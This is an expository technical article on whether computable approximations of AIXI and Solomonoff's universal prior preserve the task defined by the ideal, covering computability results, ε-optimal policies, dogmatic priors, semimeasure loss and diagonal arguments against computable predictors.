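# Whether computable approximations of AIXI keep the meaning of the task its ideal definition sets

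## The ideal definition, and what an approximation of it could lose

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown world and collects as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. At each step, the agent considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under that weighting. No computer can carry out this calculation, because it sums over all programs and no general procedure can determine which programs will finish.

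Researchers have still built systems based on the ideal definition, including algorithms with a cap on running time, agents that sample a few possible futures, and neural networks trained on the output of random programs. Others have used the same weighting of programs to state goals, such as "do what this person would answer". Each approach replaces an incomputable quantity with a computable one. A system that optimises the replacement may be doing the original task imperfectly, or it may be doing a different task that exists only because of how the approximation works. The two can produce similar behaviour for a long time.

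Here, an ideal definition is a formula that fixes what counts as doing a task well, whether or not anyone can compute it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) explains why such a formula is useful. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because defining the driving problem properly is itself a challenge. Hutter offers AIXI as an ideal definition of intelligence as a whole. He calls it "only asymptotically computable", so it cannot be implemented directly.

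### Programs and the prior M

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite set of rules for reading and writing symbols on a tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other one, given the right program. The variant relevant here reads its program bit by bit from one tape, prints its output on another, and never changes a symbol it has printed.

Suppose that coin flips supply the bits of the program. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to take the probability that the machine U then prints something beginning with the string x as the prior probability of x:

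$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that the coin flips produce it. The sum counts a program at the point where it has read just enough to print x, so no run of flips counts twice. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the contribution. A string of a million ones has a very short program, so its M is high. A typical random string of a million bits has no program much shorter than itself, and its M is close to $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

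Under M, the probability that y follows x is $M(xy)/M(x)$. Programs whose output conflicts with the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, connects this to Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus' rule of keeping every explanation that fits. He also states the property for which M is called a "universal prior": for every computable probability distribution μ, there is a constant c > 0 such that M(x) is at least c·μ(x) for all x. It follows that the predictions of M converge to those of μ when μ generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves that the total logarithmic loss of such a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most −log w, where w is that predictor's starting weight. If w is $2^{-100}$, the mixture loses at most 100 bits to that predictor over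 the whole of an infinite sequence.

Two oddities come from the ideal itself, not from approximating it. First, M depends on the choice of U, and Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice makes AIXI misbehave drastically. Second, M is not a proper probability distribution, because some programs print x and then print nothing more, which makes $M(x0)+M(x1)$ less than $M(x)$. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that no algorithm can filter such programs out, so the mixture has to include them. The word "artefact" is better kept for a feature of an agent's aim that the approximation introduces.

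### From prediction to action

M predicts a sequence that nobody influences, so it must be extended for an agent, whose actions affect what it sees next. At step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to the next action. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities for the next percept.

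The universal mixture ξ is the counterpart of M for environments. The machine now receives the actions on a separate tape, and ξ adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to those actions with the given percepts:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\ \text{begins with}\ e_{1:t}} 2^{-|p|}$$

We can also write ξ as a weighted average over a model class, the set of environments to which the prior gives weight. For AIXI, that class contains every computable environment and some that are only semicomputable, a term explained below. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call it a rather weak assumption that the true environment lies in such a large class.

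For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\ \max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\ (r_t+\cdots+r_m)\ \xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The factor ξ is the total weight of all programs that reproduce the percepts received so far and then produce the imagined future ones. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing, and this exclusion is the only learning in the formula. The bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined percepts. The sum over $e_m$ averages over what the environment might send back in the last step, and the maximum over $a_m$ assumes that the agent will choose the best action at that step. The same pair repeats for every earlier step back to the present, an alternation called expectimax. The "arg max" at the front picks the action that starts the best plan. With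 an infinite lifetime, each reward also gets a discount factor so that the total stays finite.

The formula is hard to compute for two separate reasons. The first is that the tree of possible futures grows fast. With two actions and four possible percepts, twenty steps give $8^{20}$ paths, about $10^{18}$. The tree is still finite, so a computer could in principle search it given enough time. The second is that ξ can't be computed exactly in any finite amount of time.

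### Why M can only be approached from below

One can estimate M(x) by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and introducing new ones along the way. Each time a program p prints x, the estimate increases by $2^{-|p|}$. The estimate never decreases, and it approaches M(x). A quantity is called "lower semicomputable" when a program can approach it from below in this way, without giving a bound on the remaining error. Both M and ξ are lower semicomputable, but neither is computable.

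There is no useful way to bound M(x) from above. One can start at 1 and subtract the weight of programs that have already printed something that conflicts with x, since that weight can never go to x. But other programs loop forever before they have printed enough to show whether they match x. Their weight stays in the bound permanently, because removing it would require solving the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Predictions are harder to compute than M itself. A prediction is a ratio of two totals that both keep rising, so its estimate can move in either direction. This makes it limit computable, meaning that a program can revise its guesses and end up right without ever being able to confirm it.

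A better algorithm would not remove the gap, because every computable predictor permanently disagrees with M on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows this with a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor of bits, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's two probabilities at each step and appending a bit that received at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the true next bit more than an even chance. On the same sequence, M eventually gives the true next bit a probability near one. The disagreement need not occur on a sequence that anyone cares about.

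Sterkenburg argues that a universal predictor should detect every computable pattern and also be computable itself, and that Solomonoff's construction does not meet both requirements. He goes on to question its standing as a theoretical ideal for machine learning. This objection has some force against approximations of AIXI too, since they give up the universality that made the ideal attractive. It has less force when someone uses the prior to define a task, because a definition can specify a task without being a method for carrying it out.

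### A prior as the definition of a task

AIXI's task is to maximise a reward that arrives from outside, but the mathematics doesn't require this. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a general utility function on histories and show that, for continuous utilities, an optimal policy still exists. A designer can therefore have the agent maximise a different score, including one that depends on a prediction.

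A record of the questions a person has faced and the answers she gave can be encoded as a string x, with a new question appended. "What she would answer" is then defined as the continuation to which M assigns high probability given x, and an action scores high if she would endorse it in this sense. People have seriously proposed definitions like this. Their appeal is that a finite record and a fixed formula give a definite answer to questions she never faced, without anyone having to write down her values. The answer is a mathematical fact determined by x and U, whether or not anyone has calculated it, like the trillionth digit of π.

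An invented example shows how things can go wrong. A woman has answered a long list of yes-or-no questions about how she wants her affairs handled. The next question is whether to keep a box of old letters. An agent can keep the letters or burn them. Keeping scores the probability that she would answer "yes", and burning scores the probability of "no". Suppose that only two programs of any weight reproduce her record:

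- P has 20 bits, needs $10^9$ steps to print the record and the new answer, and prints "yes".
- Q has 26 bits, needs $10^3$ steps to do the same, and prints "no".

One can picture P as a compact model that simulates her deliberations at length, and Q as a rule of thumb that is slightly longer to write down but very quick to apply. Real programs that fit a person's record would be far longer, but only the six-bit difference affects the odds. The ideal weights are $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-26}$, so the odds of "yes" against "no" are $2^6$, or 64 to 1. The probability of "yes" is 64/65, about 0.985, and the agent should keep the letters.

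Now give each program a limited number of steps and count only those that finish.

| Steps allowed per program | Finished | Weight of "yes" | Weight of "no" | Computed chance of "yes" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | none | 0 | 0 | undefined | none |
| $10^3$ | Q | 0 | $2^{-26}$ | 0 | burn |
| $10^6$ | Q | 0 | $2^{-26}$ | 0 | burn |
| $10^8$ | Q | 0 | $2^{-26}$ | 0 | burn |
| $10^9$ | P and Q | $2^{-20}$ | $2^{-26}$ | 0.985 | keep |

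With $10^6$ steps the agent burns the letters with complete confidence. Somebody who raised the budget a hundredfold as a check would see no change and might reasonably conclude that the result is stable. At $10^8$ steps, nothing distinguishes P from the many other unfinished programs, most of which may loop forever. The upper bound doesn't help either, because a single 10-bit program that never settles leaves a weight of $2^{-10}$ open, about 65,000 times the weight of Q. The bound is therefore compatible with either answer at every budget.

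Whichever program produces the "no" here is selected because it runs fast. The ideal definition does not consider speed, so the preference for burning is an artefact of the approximation.

### Two ways of coping

A designer with $10^6$ steps can have the agent maximise the number that those steps produce. That number is a surrogate objective, a computable quantity that stands in for the one in the ideal definition. The method is simple, and most working systems use it in some form. But it changes what counts as a mistake, because an agent that burns the letters does perfectly by the surrogate's standard. A more capable optimiser would only burn them more reliably. The surrogate also gives the agent no reason to want P to finish.

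The other way keeps the ideal definition as the target and treats its value as unknown to the agent. The fact about M is settled but nobody has computed it, so the agent's uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. Suppose, in the invented case, that the agent has examined many shorter records for which slow programs did finish, and that in 30 percent of them a shorter, slower program reversed the early answer. It might then put the chance of "yes" under the ideal at about 0.3 × 0.985, or 0.295. If it had to choose at once and the two mistakes were equally bad, it would burn the letters, as the surrogate agent does. But if wrongly burning them meant a loss of 10 and wrongly keeping them a loss of 1, the expected loss would be 2.95 from burning and about 0.7 from keeping, so this agent would keep them. The surrogate agent, which computes the chance of "yes" as zero, would burn them however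 large the finite loss from wrongly doing so. Only the agent with the ideal as its target would have a reason to accept some loss in exchange for more computing time.

The second agent also maximises a number it has computed, and one might fairly call that number a surrogate too. The 30 percent comes from records that were easy enough to check, and the pattern may not extend to harder ones. If the estimate is badly off, the agent may behave no better. The approach ensures only that the agent's number is an estimate of something, that further computation counts as evidence about it, and that the agent can be wrong by its own standard. How much this helps in practice depends on how good the estimates are, and the definition of M provides no method for making them.

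### Four tests

"Keeping the meaning" of a definition is too vague to check as it stands. Four more specific properties can take its place.

An approximation passes the *convergence* test if its objective approaches the ideal one as computing resources grow without limit and the data stay fixed. Counting finished programs passes, and the letters are safe from $10^9$ steps onward. A prior that permanently penalises programs for their running time might never give P the weight it has under the ideal definition, and could then fail in this example however much computing power it had. Passing guarantees little, because an approximation that passes could still behave in any way at the computing budgets available in practice.

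An approximation has *a known error at a given budget* if the designer can state in advance how far the computed value can be from the ideal one. Some shortcuts meet this standard, such as ignoring everything after a certain horizon. Leike proves that, with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that does this misjudges a policy's value by at most the share of the discount weight beyond the horizon. With a discount of 0.99 per step, looking 459 steps ahead brings the error below 0.01 in every environment. Limiting the running time of programs gives no such guarantee. In the example, the computed probability is wrong by 0.985, almost the largest possible error, until the last moment.

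*The same ranking of actions.* An agent chooses by comparing the values of its actions, so even a small error matters if it changes their order, and a large one can be harmless if it doesn't. Another lemma in Leike shows that if two environments' predictions under a policy differ by at most δ, the policy's values in those environments also differ by at most δ. The difference in predictions is measured by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any one event. If the approximation stays within δ of the ideal for every policy, then any two policies whose ideal values are more than 2δ apart keep their order. Policies closer than that may switch order. For the letters, δ is 0.985, so the guarantee would require a gap of more than 1.97 on a scale that ends at 1, and the ranking does reverse.

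*Agreement on questions the data do not test.* Two approximations can match every observation so far and still disagree about what would happen if the agent did something new. Leike shows that a Bayesian agent of the ideal agent's type learns the value of the policy it follows but in general does not learn the value of actions it does not take, because it receives no evidence about them. Its estimates for those actions depend heavily on the prior. An approximation changes the prior by dropping some programs and giving others more weight, and the agent gets no data about the untaken actions that could correct the change. The test is therefore whether the approximation agrees with the ideal, which may itself be wrong about the world. P and Q agree on every answer in the woman's record. If the agent follows Q and burns the letters, and nobody ever asks her the question, the record will never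 contain the answer that would distinguish P from Q.

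## Approximations that are correct only in the limit

Adding up the programs that have finished gives an estimate that converges to M. An agent must also turn such estimates into values for whole plans, compare the values and pick an action, and convergence can fail at each step. Leike and Hutter worked out in 2015 where convergence fails for AIXI and how to repair it. The longer journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), adds further agents and cleaner proofs.

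### Degrees of incomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies problems by how far they are from being computable. The computable problems, $\Delta_1$, are at the bottom. Whether a given program ever halts is one step harder. It halts if *there is* a number of steps after which it stops, so a search can confirm a yes but never a no. Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_1$. Whether a program halts on every input is harder still. It does if *for every* input *there is* a number of steps after which it stops. No search can confirm either answer, and problems of this form make up the class $\Pi_2$. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" leads one level up.

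Equivalently, $\Delta_2$ contains what a computer could work out if it had an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program halts. $\Delta_3$ contains what it could work out with a stronger oracle, which can also tell whether programs that use the first oracle halt.

$\Delta_2$ matters here because it is also the class of limit-computable problems. A program solves such a problem by repeatedly revising its guess. Leike and Hutter describe this program as an anytime algorithm, since one can stop it at any time and take the current guess. They require any ideal for a "perfect agent" to be limit computable, because no ordinary machine can approach anything higher, and an ideal that no machine can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. This requirement is modest because it does not limit how long the approach may take.

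### Why the choice of an action may never settle

The value of an action under ξ meets the requirement as long as rewards are never negative. Like a prediction from M, it is a ratio of two rising totals. The numerator is the weighted reward that programs matching the history would deliver, and the denominator is the total weight of those programs. Estimates of the ratio may rise and fall, but they converge.

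Comparing two such values is the difficult part. Suppose that an agent can go left or right, that both actions are worth exactly 0.5, and that its estimates develop as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Stage | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.53 | left |
| 100 | 0.507 | 0.512 | right |
| 1,000 | 0.5011 | 0.5006 | left |
| 10,000 | 0.50005 | 0.50012 | right |

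Both columns converge, but the action with the higher estimate can keep changing forever. The program may therefore never settle on an action in an exact tie, even though either would be equally good. If right were worth 0.50001, its estimate would eventually stay higher, and the first four rows could look exactly the same. A rule such as "go left if the two are tied" gives a well-defined policy, but following it requires determining whether the two limits are equal, which puts the policy in $\Delta_3$.

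Leike and Hutter therefore require only that a policy be ε-optimal, meaning that its value after every history is within ε of the best achievable. To see why this helps, suppose the agent keeps its current choice until another's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher. In the table, it starts with left and never changes, because right's estimate is never more than 0.005 higher. In general, the estimates eventually fluctuate by much less than the margin. After that point every switch brings a real gain, so only finitely many switches can follow, and the final choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. Leike and Hutter's own proof rounds the values to a grid instead. Small losses at successive steps add up, so the margin has to shrink over a long life. Leike and Hutter allow it to shrink to zero at any computable rate, and the agent's value then converges to the optimum.

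AIXI's original definition contains a second obstacle. For an infinite lifetime, Hutter had defined value by taking a lifetime of m steps and letting m grow, which gives weight only to histories that go on forever. Consider an action that pays 1, after which the environment ends, and another that pays 0.01, after which the environment continues forever and pays nothing. The original definition prefers the second. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive definition, which counts each reward with the probability that it arrives, and so prefers the first. The change also lowers the agent's place in the hierarchy by one level:

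| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI with recursive value | $\Delta_3$, as hard as halting | $\Delta_2$, as hard as halting |
| AIXI with original value, infinite lifetime | $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |

The Δ entries are upper bounds. The rest are lower bounds, which Leike and Hutter prove for specially built universal machines. "As hard as halting" means that the policy could be used to solve the halting problem, and "$\Pi_2$-hard" means that it could be used to decide whether a program halts on every input. The middle row contains the main positive result, which is that a program can approach an AIXI with an infinite horizon to within any ε. With the original definition, allowing a margin of ε doesn't always make such an approximation possible.

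Both papers state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove something weaker for the recursive version, because the halting problem is itself limit computable and a policy that solves it could be too. Leike and Hutter show that exact ties can force an agent to solve $\Pi_2$-hard problems, but only for an agent that is optimal in one constructed environment, not for AIXI's own mixture. On a universal machine that produced no exact ties, recursive AIXI would be limit computable without modification.

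### Acting before the limit

These guarantees concern a fixed history and an unlimited number of stages, but an agent in the world has to stop computing and act. No program can detect when the choice has settled to within ε, because we could run such a program until it detected this and so compute the ε-optimal policy, which is not computable.

Leike and Hutter prove that for some universal machines, no computable rule can determine when to stop approximating AIXI, even if the resulting policy may fall short of the optimum by as much as 1/9 of the reward scale. They build an environment that at some point shows the agent a number n, which stands for a program. One action then gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. They give this environment enough weight in the mixture that the right action is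 better than the wrong one by at least 1/8. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose correctly for every n, which would solve the halting problem.

Exact AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine, for a different reason. If its policy were computable, some computable environment would give reward 0 while the agent followed that policy and reward 1 forever after it first deviated. This environment has some positive weight w in the prior, so deviating is always worth at least w. As the zeros accumulated, AIXI would come to expect less than w from continuing, so it would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out any computable policy whose shortfall from the optimal value shrinks to zero, because the shortfall would eventually have to fall below w.

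At a finite stage the agent has a current choice, but the error of that choice is unknown, as with the woman's agent in the letters example at $10^8$ steps. If a designer imposes a schedule, say a million stages per decision, the result is an ordinary computable policy, and the theorem about the limit no longer applies to it.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove what no computable policy can do. They call a policy π weakly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its average shortfall vanishes in every member μ of the class:

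$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\right]\to 0$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step t, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the value that π achieves from there, and $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the best achievable value. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. The proof resembles Putnam's argument about predictors. For any computable policy that chooses between two actions, one can build a computable environment that runs the policy to predict its action, then gives reward 0 for that action and 1 for the other. The best value is always 1 and the policy always gets 0, so the average shortfall stays at 1.

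Lattimore and Hutter don't regard this as fatal. The hostile environment is about as complex as the policy itself, and the world is not generally set up to defeat one particular agent, although another learning agent might try to. A policy with access to true randomness might avoid the problem, but they consider this unlikely for the full class of environments. Randomness does work for smaller classes, including some simple environments with finitely many states. They also note that people usually care about behaviour before the infinite limit.

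Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI stops exploring too early to be weakly asymptotically optimal, so a computable agent that lacks this property hasn't necessarily departed from AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable agent that has the property for all computable environments, including random ones, provided that its effective horizon grows slowly enough. The agent explores whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so and otherwise acts much like AIXI. A program can approach this agent's choice after any given history, but the theorem shows that no computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for all these environments.

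Even an asymptotically optimal agent may not be useful. An agent that enters a state of permanent zero reward counts as optimal from then on, because no action there could earn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) makes the same point with an agent that "commits suicide" on its first step. The paper's proposed agent is also incomputable, but would be computable with a finite model class.

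People can disagree about which level of computability to require. One can treat convergence, however slow, as the minimum, because an ideal that no program converges to is hard to connect with anything a computer does. But the real goal is practical usefulness, which favors a stricter standard, such as an algorithm that reaches any requested accuracy and then stops, or one that runs in polynomial time. A looser standard is also possible. A theory might describe an endless series of better and better agents, each of which a program can approach, with no best agent, and leave the builder to decide how far along the series to go. Ideas that work at one level can fail at another, as the asymptotically optimal agent does. Limit computability is too weak a standard for someone who must rely on an agent at a given budget, because an agent can meet it even if its error is unknown at every budget.

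### What an ε-optimal agent is close to

The margin ε is measured in expected reward under ξ, which depends on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much this choice can matter by constructing a "dogmatic prior".

Pick any computable policy π, for instance "do nothing". Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent follows π, and pays zero forever once the agent deviates. Then form a new mixture from the two:

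$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture of ν and ξ is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps some positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1+δ). With δ = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 percent sure that deviating from π leads to permanent zero reward, and deviating has an expected value of at most δ/(1+δ), or about 0.0099. As long as the expected value of following π is above 0.01, AIXI with this prior follows π and never learns that its belief about deviating is false.

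A good approximation inherits the problem. If following π has an expected value of 0.5, deviating from it lowers that value by at least 0.49 under ξ′, so any agent that is ε-optimal with ε = 0.1 must also follow π. A crude approximation that happened to leave out ν might serve its owner much better, but error bounds would then favour the agent that follows π. The agent's obedience to π comes from the ideal definition, not from the way a computer approximates it.

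Leike and Hutter apply their results to the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which is a policy's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI scores highest if it and the measure use the same universal machine. With a suitable dogmatic prior, however, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and the measure's machine can be chosen so that doing nothing scores close to the highest. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Pareto optimality, another sense in which AIXI was supposed to be the best agent, therefore does not set it apart from any other policy, and they conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory".

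Even if nobody would choose such a machine, ruling it out requires a criterion for which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have not succeeded. The choice matters less in pure prediction, where data arrive whatever the predictor believes and a bad machine causes only a bounded number of extra errors on computable sequences. An agent, however, may never see the data that would correct it. Leike and Hutter suggest adding deliberate exploration, which would help if the agent's fear were false but would be disastrous if it were justified. Being close to AIXI is therefore evidence that an agent does the task well only to the extent that the prior already suits the task.

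### Probabilities that sum to less than one

Even after someone has fixed the universal machine, part of the definition remains open. Like M, ξ loses some probability at each step to programs that fall silent. Wyeth and Hutter call the missing amount the semimeasure loss. For a string x and next symbols a, it is

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a \nu(xa)$$

If the only possible continuations of x have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 given x, then 20% of the probability of x is missing. An agent that maximises expected reward needs to know what reward to expect in that missing 20%.

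The usual reading treats the missing probability as a chance of death, in which the environment ends and the agent keeps the rewards it has collected but gets no more. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for this reading. They find it just as natural to say that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant. On this second reading, ξ stands for a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among the continuations. They use the Choquet integral to evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. A third option, which goes back to Solomonoff, ignores the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and rescales the remaining predictions so that they sum to one.

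Wyeth and Hutter give a small environment in which the interpretation of missing probability can change what the agent does. At each step the agent picks action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Whenever the agent picks action 2, half of the probability goes missing before the reward arrives. Always picking action 1 is worth 1 under every interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter calculate that always picking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the loss means death. The other values below follow from applying the other definitions to the same environment.

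| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always picking action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only histories that last forever count (AIXI's original value) | 0 | action 1 |
| Death, with no further reward | 2/3 | action 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst possible continuation | 4/3 | action 2 |
| Rescaling the remaining predictions | 2 | action 2 |

The third row exceeds the second because the worst possible reward in this environment is 1, not 0. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation yields no reward, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that the death and ignorance readings then give the same value. Standard AIXI meets this condition, which may be why the choice between the readings attracted little attention. The choice matters again once a designer gives the agent another utility function. Under the death reading, subtracting 1 from every reward can turn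 an agent that avoids the end of its environment into one that seeks it, because zero becomes the best outcome available. The subtraction would change nothing if the probabilities summed to one.

The readings also differ in how well a program can approximate them. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the optimal value under the worst-case rule is lower semicomputable if the utility function is nonnegative, lower semicomputable, and continuous in the sense that a long enough stretch of history nearly fixes the utility. An estimate at any finite stage is then a lower bound on the true value. The death reading doesn't guarantee such a bound in general when rewards can be negative. The practical gain is smaller than it may seem, because limit computability was already enough for Leike and Hutter's ε-optimal policies, and the agent can't tell from a lower bound how far above it the true value lies. Wyeth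 and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

An implementation has to put some number in place of the missing probability, and at a finite stage, unlike the ideal, it cannot distinguish silent programs from slow ones. Suppose that two actions are both worth 0.6, but the programs behind half of the second action's value have not finished. Code that treats missing probability as death will estimate the second action at 0.3 and make the agent avoid it as if it were dangerous, although its consequences are only slow to compute. Code that rescales treats the finished programs as representative of the unfinished ones, which is how the agent in the letters example became certain that it should burn the letters.

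## Computable substitutes for Solomonoff's prior

In their repairs, Leike and Hutter keep the incomputable prior in the definition and look for programs that approach it. A designer can instead use a computable prior, which removes the question of when to stop computing because a program can evaluate it to any requested accuracy and then halt. But every computable prior fails on some pattern that M would learn, so the designer has to decide which patterns to give up.

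### The diagonal argument

Putnam's argument against computable predictors builds a sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and appending the bit to which it assigns the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. A simple predictor to try this on is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a 1 as the number of ones so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two.

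| Data so far | Predicted chance of 1 | Bit appended | Probability that bit had |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

On the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, because it uses only the counts of zeros and ones so far and the next bit is never the more frequent one. Its logarithmic loss is therefore at least one bit per symbol, while a very short program predicts the sequence perfectly. Laplace's rule also gives the whole infinite sequence probability zero, because each new bit multiplies the probability by at most one half.

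Step 2 needs care if the predictor's probabilities can only be approximated ever more closely, because no program can then always recognise an exact tie. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) handles this by estimating each probability to a chosen accuracy. The bit that looks less likely may then have a true probability slightly above one half, which makes no practical difference.

Adding the missing pattern to the predictor always leaves another sequence of this kind. For example, a predictor that gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence learns the alternation quickly. But it is also computable, so the three steps apply to it too. They produce 10010101…, which starts with 10 and then alternates.

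Averaging all the computable predictors doesn't help either. Their weighted average exists mathematically and would learn every computable pattern, but Sterkenburg points out that no program can list exactly the computable predictors, just as no program can list exactly the programs that always produce an answer. Solomonoff gets around this by widening the class to include programs that may stop printing at some point. A program can list this wider class, which includes M. The construction above doesn't apply to M because step 1 might never finish.

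### Why the ideal's predictions resist approximation from below

Dividing one rising estimate by another does not approach M's predictions from below, and Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter gives a short proof that no other method does either.

If such a method existed, a program could feed the ideal predictor longer and longer runs of ones and compute lower bounds on the probability of another 1. At some point a bound must exceed one half, because the endless run of ones is computable and the predictor learns every computable sequence. The program then appends a 0, continues with ones until a bound exceeds one half again, appends another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below one half. This contradicts the assumption that the predictor learns every computable sequence.

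The argument needs only lower bounds, which is why it reaches further than Putnam's. The ideal predictions are therefore limit computable and nothing better.

Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods and looking for the best one doesn't work either. Putnam's three steps apply unchanged to a computer that can consult a halting oracle, so no limit-computable predictor learns everything that limit-computable predictors can learn. Sterkenburg notes that the two proofs rule out the same approach at every higher level of the hierarchy.

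### General predictors have to be complex

A designer might settle for a predictor that learns all reasonably simple sequences. Legg asks how simple such a predictor can be. He measures both by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence or computes the predictor. His predictors predict a single next bit instead of giving probabilities, and they learn a sequence if, after some point, they are always right.

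Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have complexity of at least n, give or take a constant. The proof uses the diagonal argument, in which adding a few fixed instructions to a predictor makes a program that prints a sequence on which the predictor fails. If those instructions take 50 bits, a 900-bit predictor fails on some sequence of complexity at most 950, so it can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000.

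The theorem allows simple predictors to learn some very complex sequences. For example, a random block of a million bits, repeated forever, has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short predictor that checks for repetition will learn it.

Legg also shows that predictors close to the lower bound exist. Their complexity comes from a built-in number h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed one more symbol than the data so far contains. It then discards those that conflict with the data and follows the first remaining one in a fixed order. Writing down h takes about n bits, and no general method can find it. If the value used is too high, the predictor eventually waits forever. If it is too low, the predictor acts once the faster programs have printed enough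 symbols and may never wait for the slow one that is right, which is how the agent with the letters missed program P.

Even a designer who had the right predictor couldn't prove that it was right. Legg shows that any consistent formal system rich enough to state the claim has a complexity threshold. For any n above the threshold, the system cannot prove, for any particular predictor, that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search for such a proof for a very large n and print the predictor it names. That predictor would have a short description, which contradicts the lower bound on its complexity. For reasonable choices of system and machine, Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits.

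These results look much less severe once running time is considered. Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit within $2^n$ steps. The predictor runs each program of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and predicts with the first one that agrees with the data. Any other computable time limit would also work. A predictor therefore needs to be complex only for sequences that take longer to compute than any limit fixed in advance. The simple predictor is far too slow to use, but a designer who cares only about what is learnable in principle can cover every pattern within a chosen time limit.

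### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the standard answers to the two best-known problems with Solomonoff's prior don't work together, because computable approximations of the prior needn't converge with one another. The first problem is that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and defenders answer that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that computers can approximate it.

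The claim about convergence rests on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. A probability distribution p is "absolutely continuous" with respect to another, p′, if every event with positive probability under p also has positive probability under p′. The theorem says that if this holds, and both distributions give every finite string a positive probability, then with probability one under p, the total variation distance between them goes to zero as both update on the same data.

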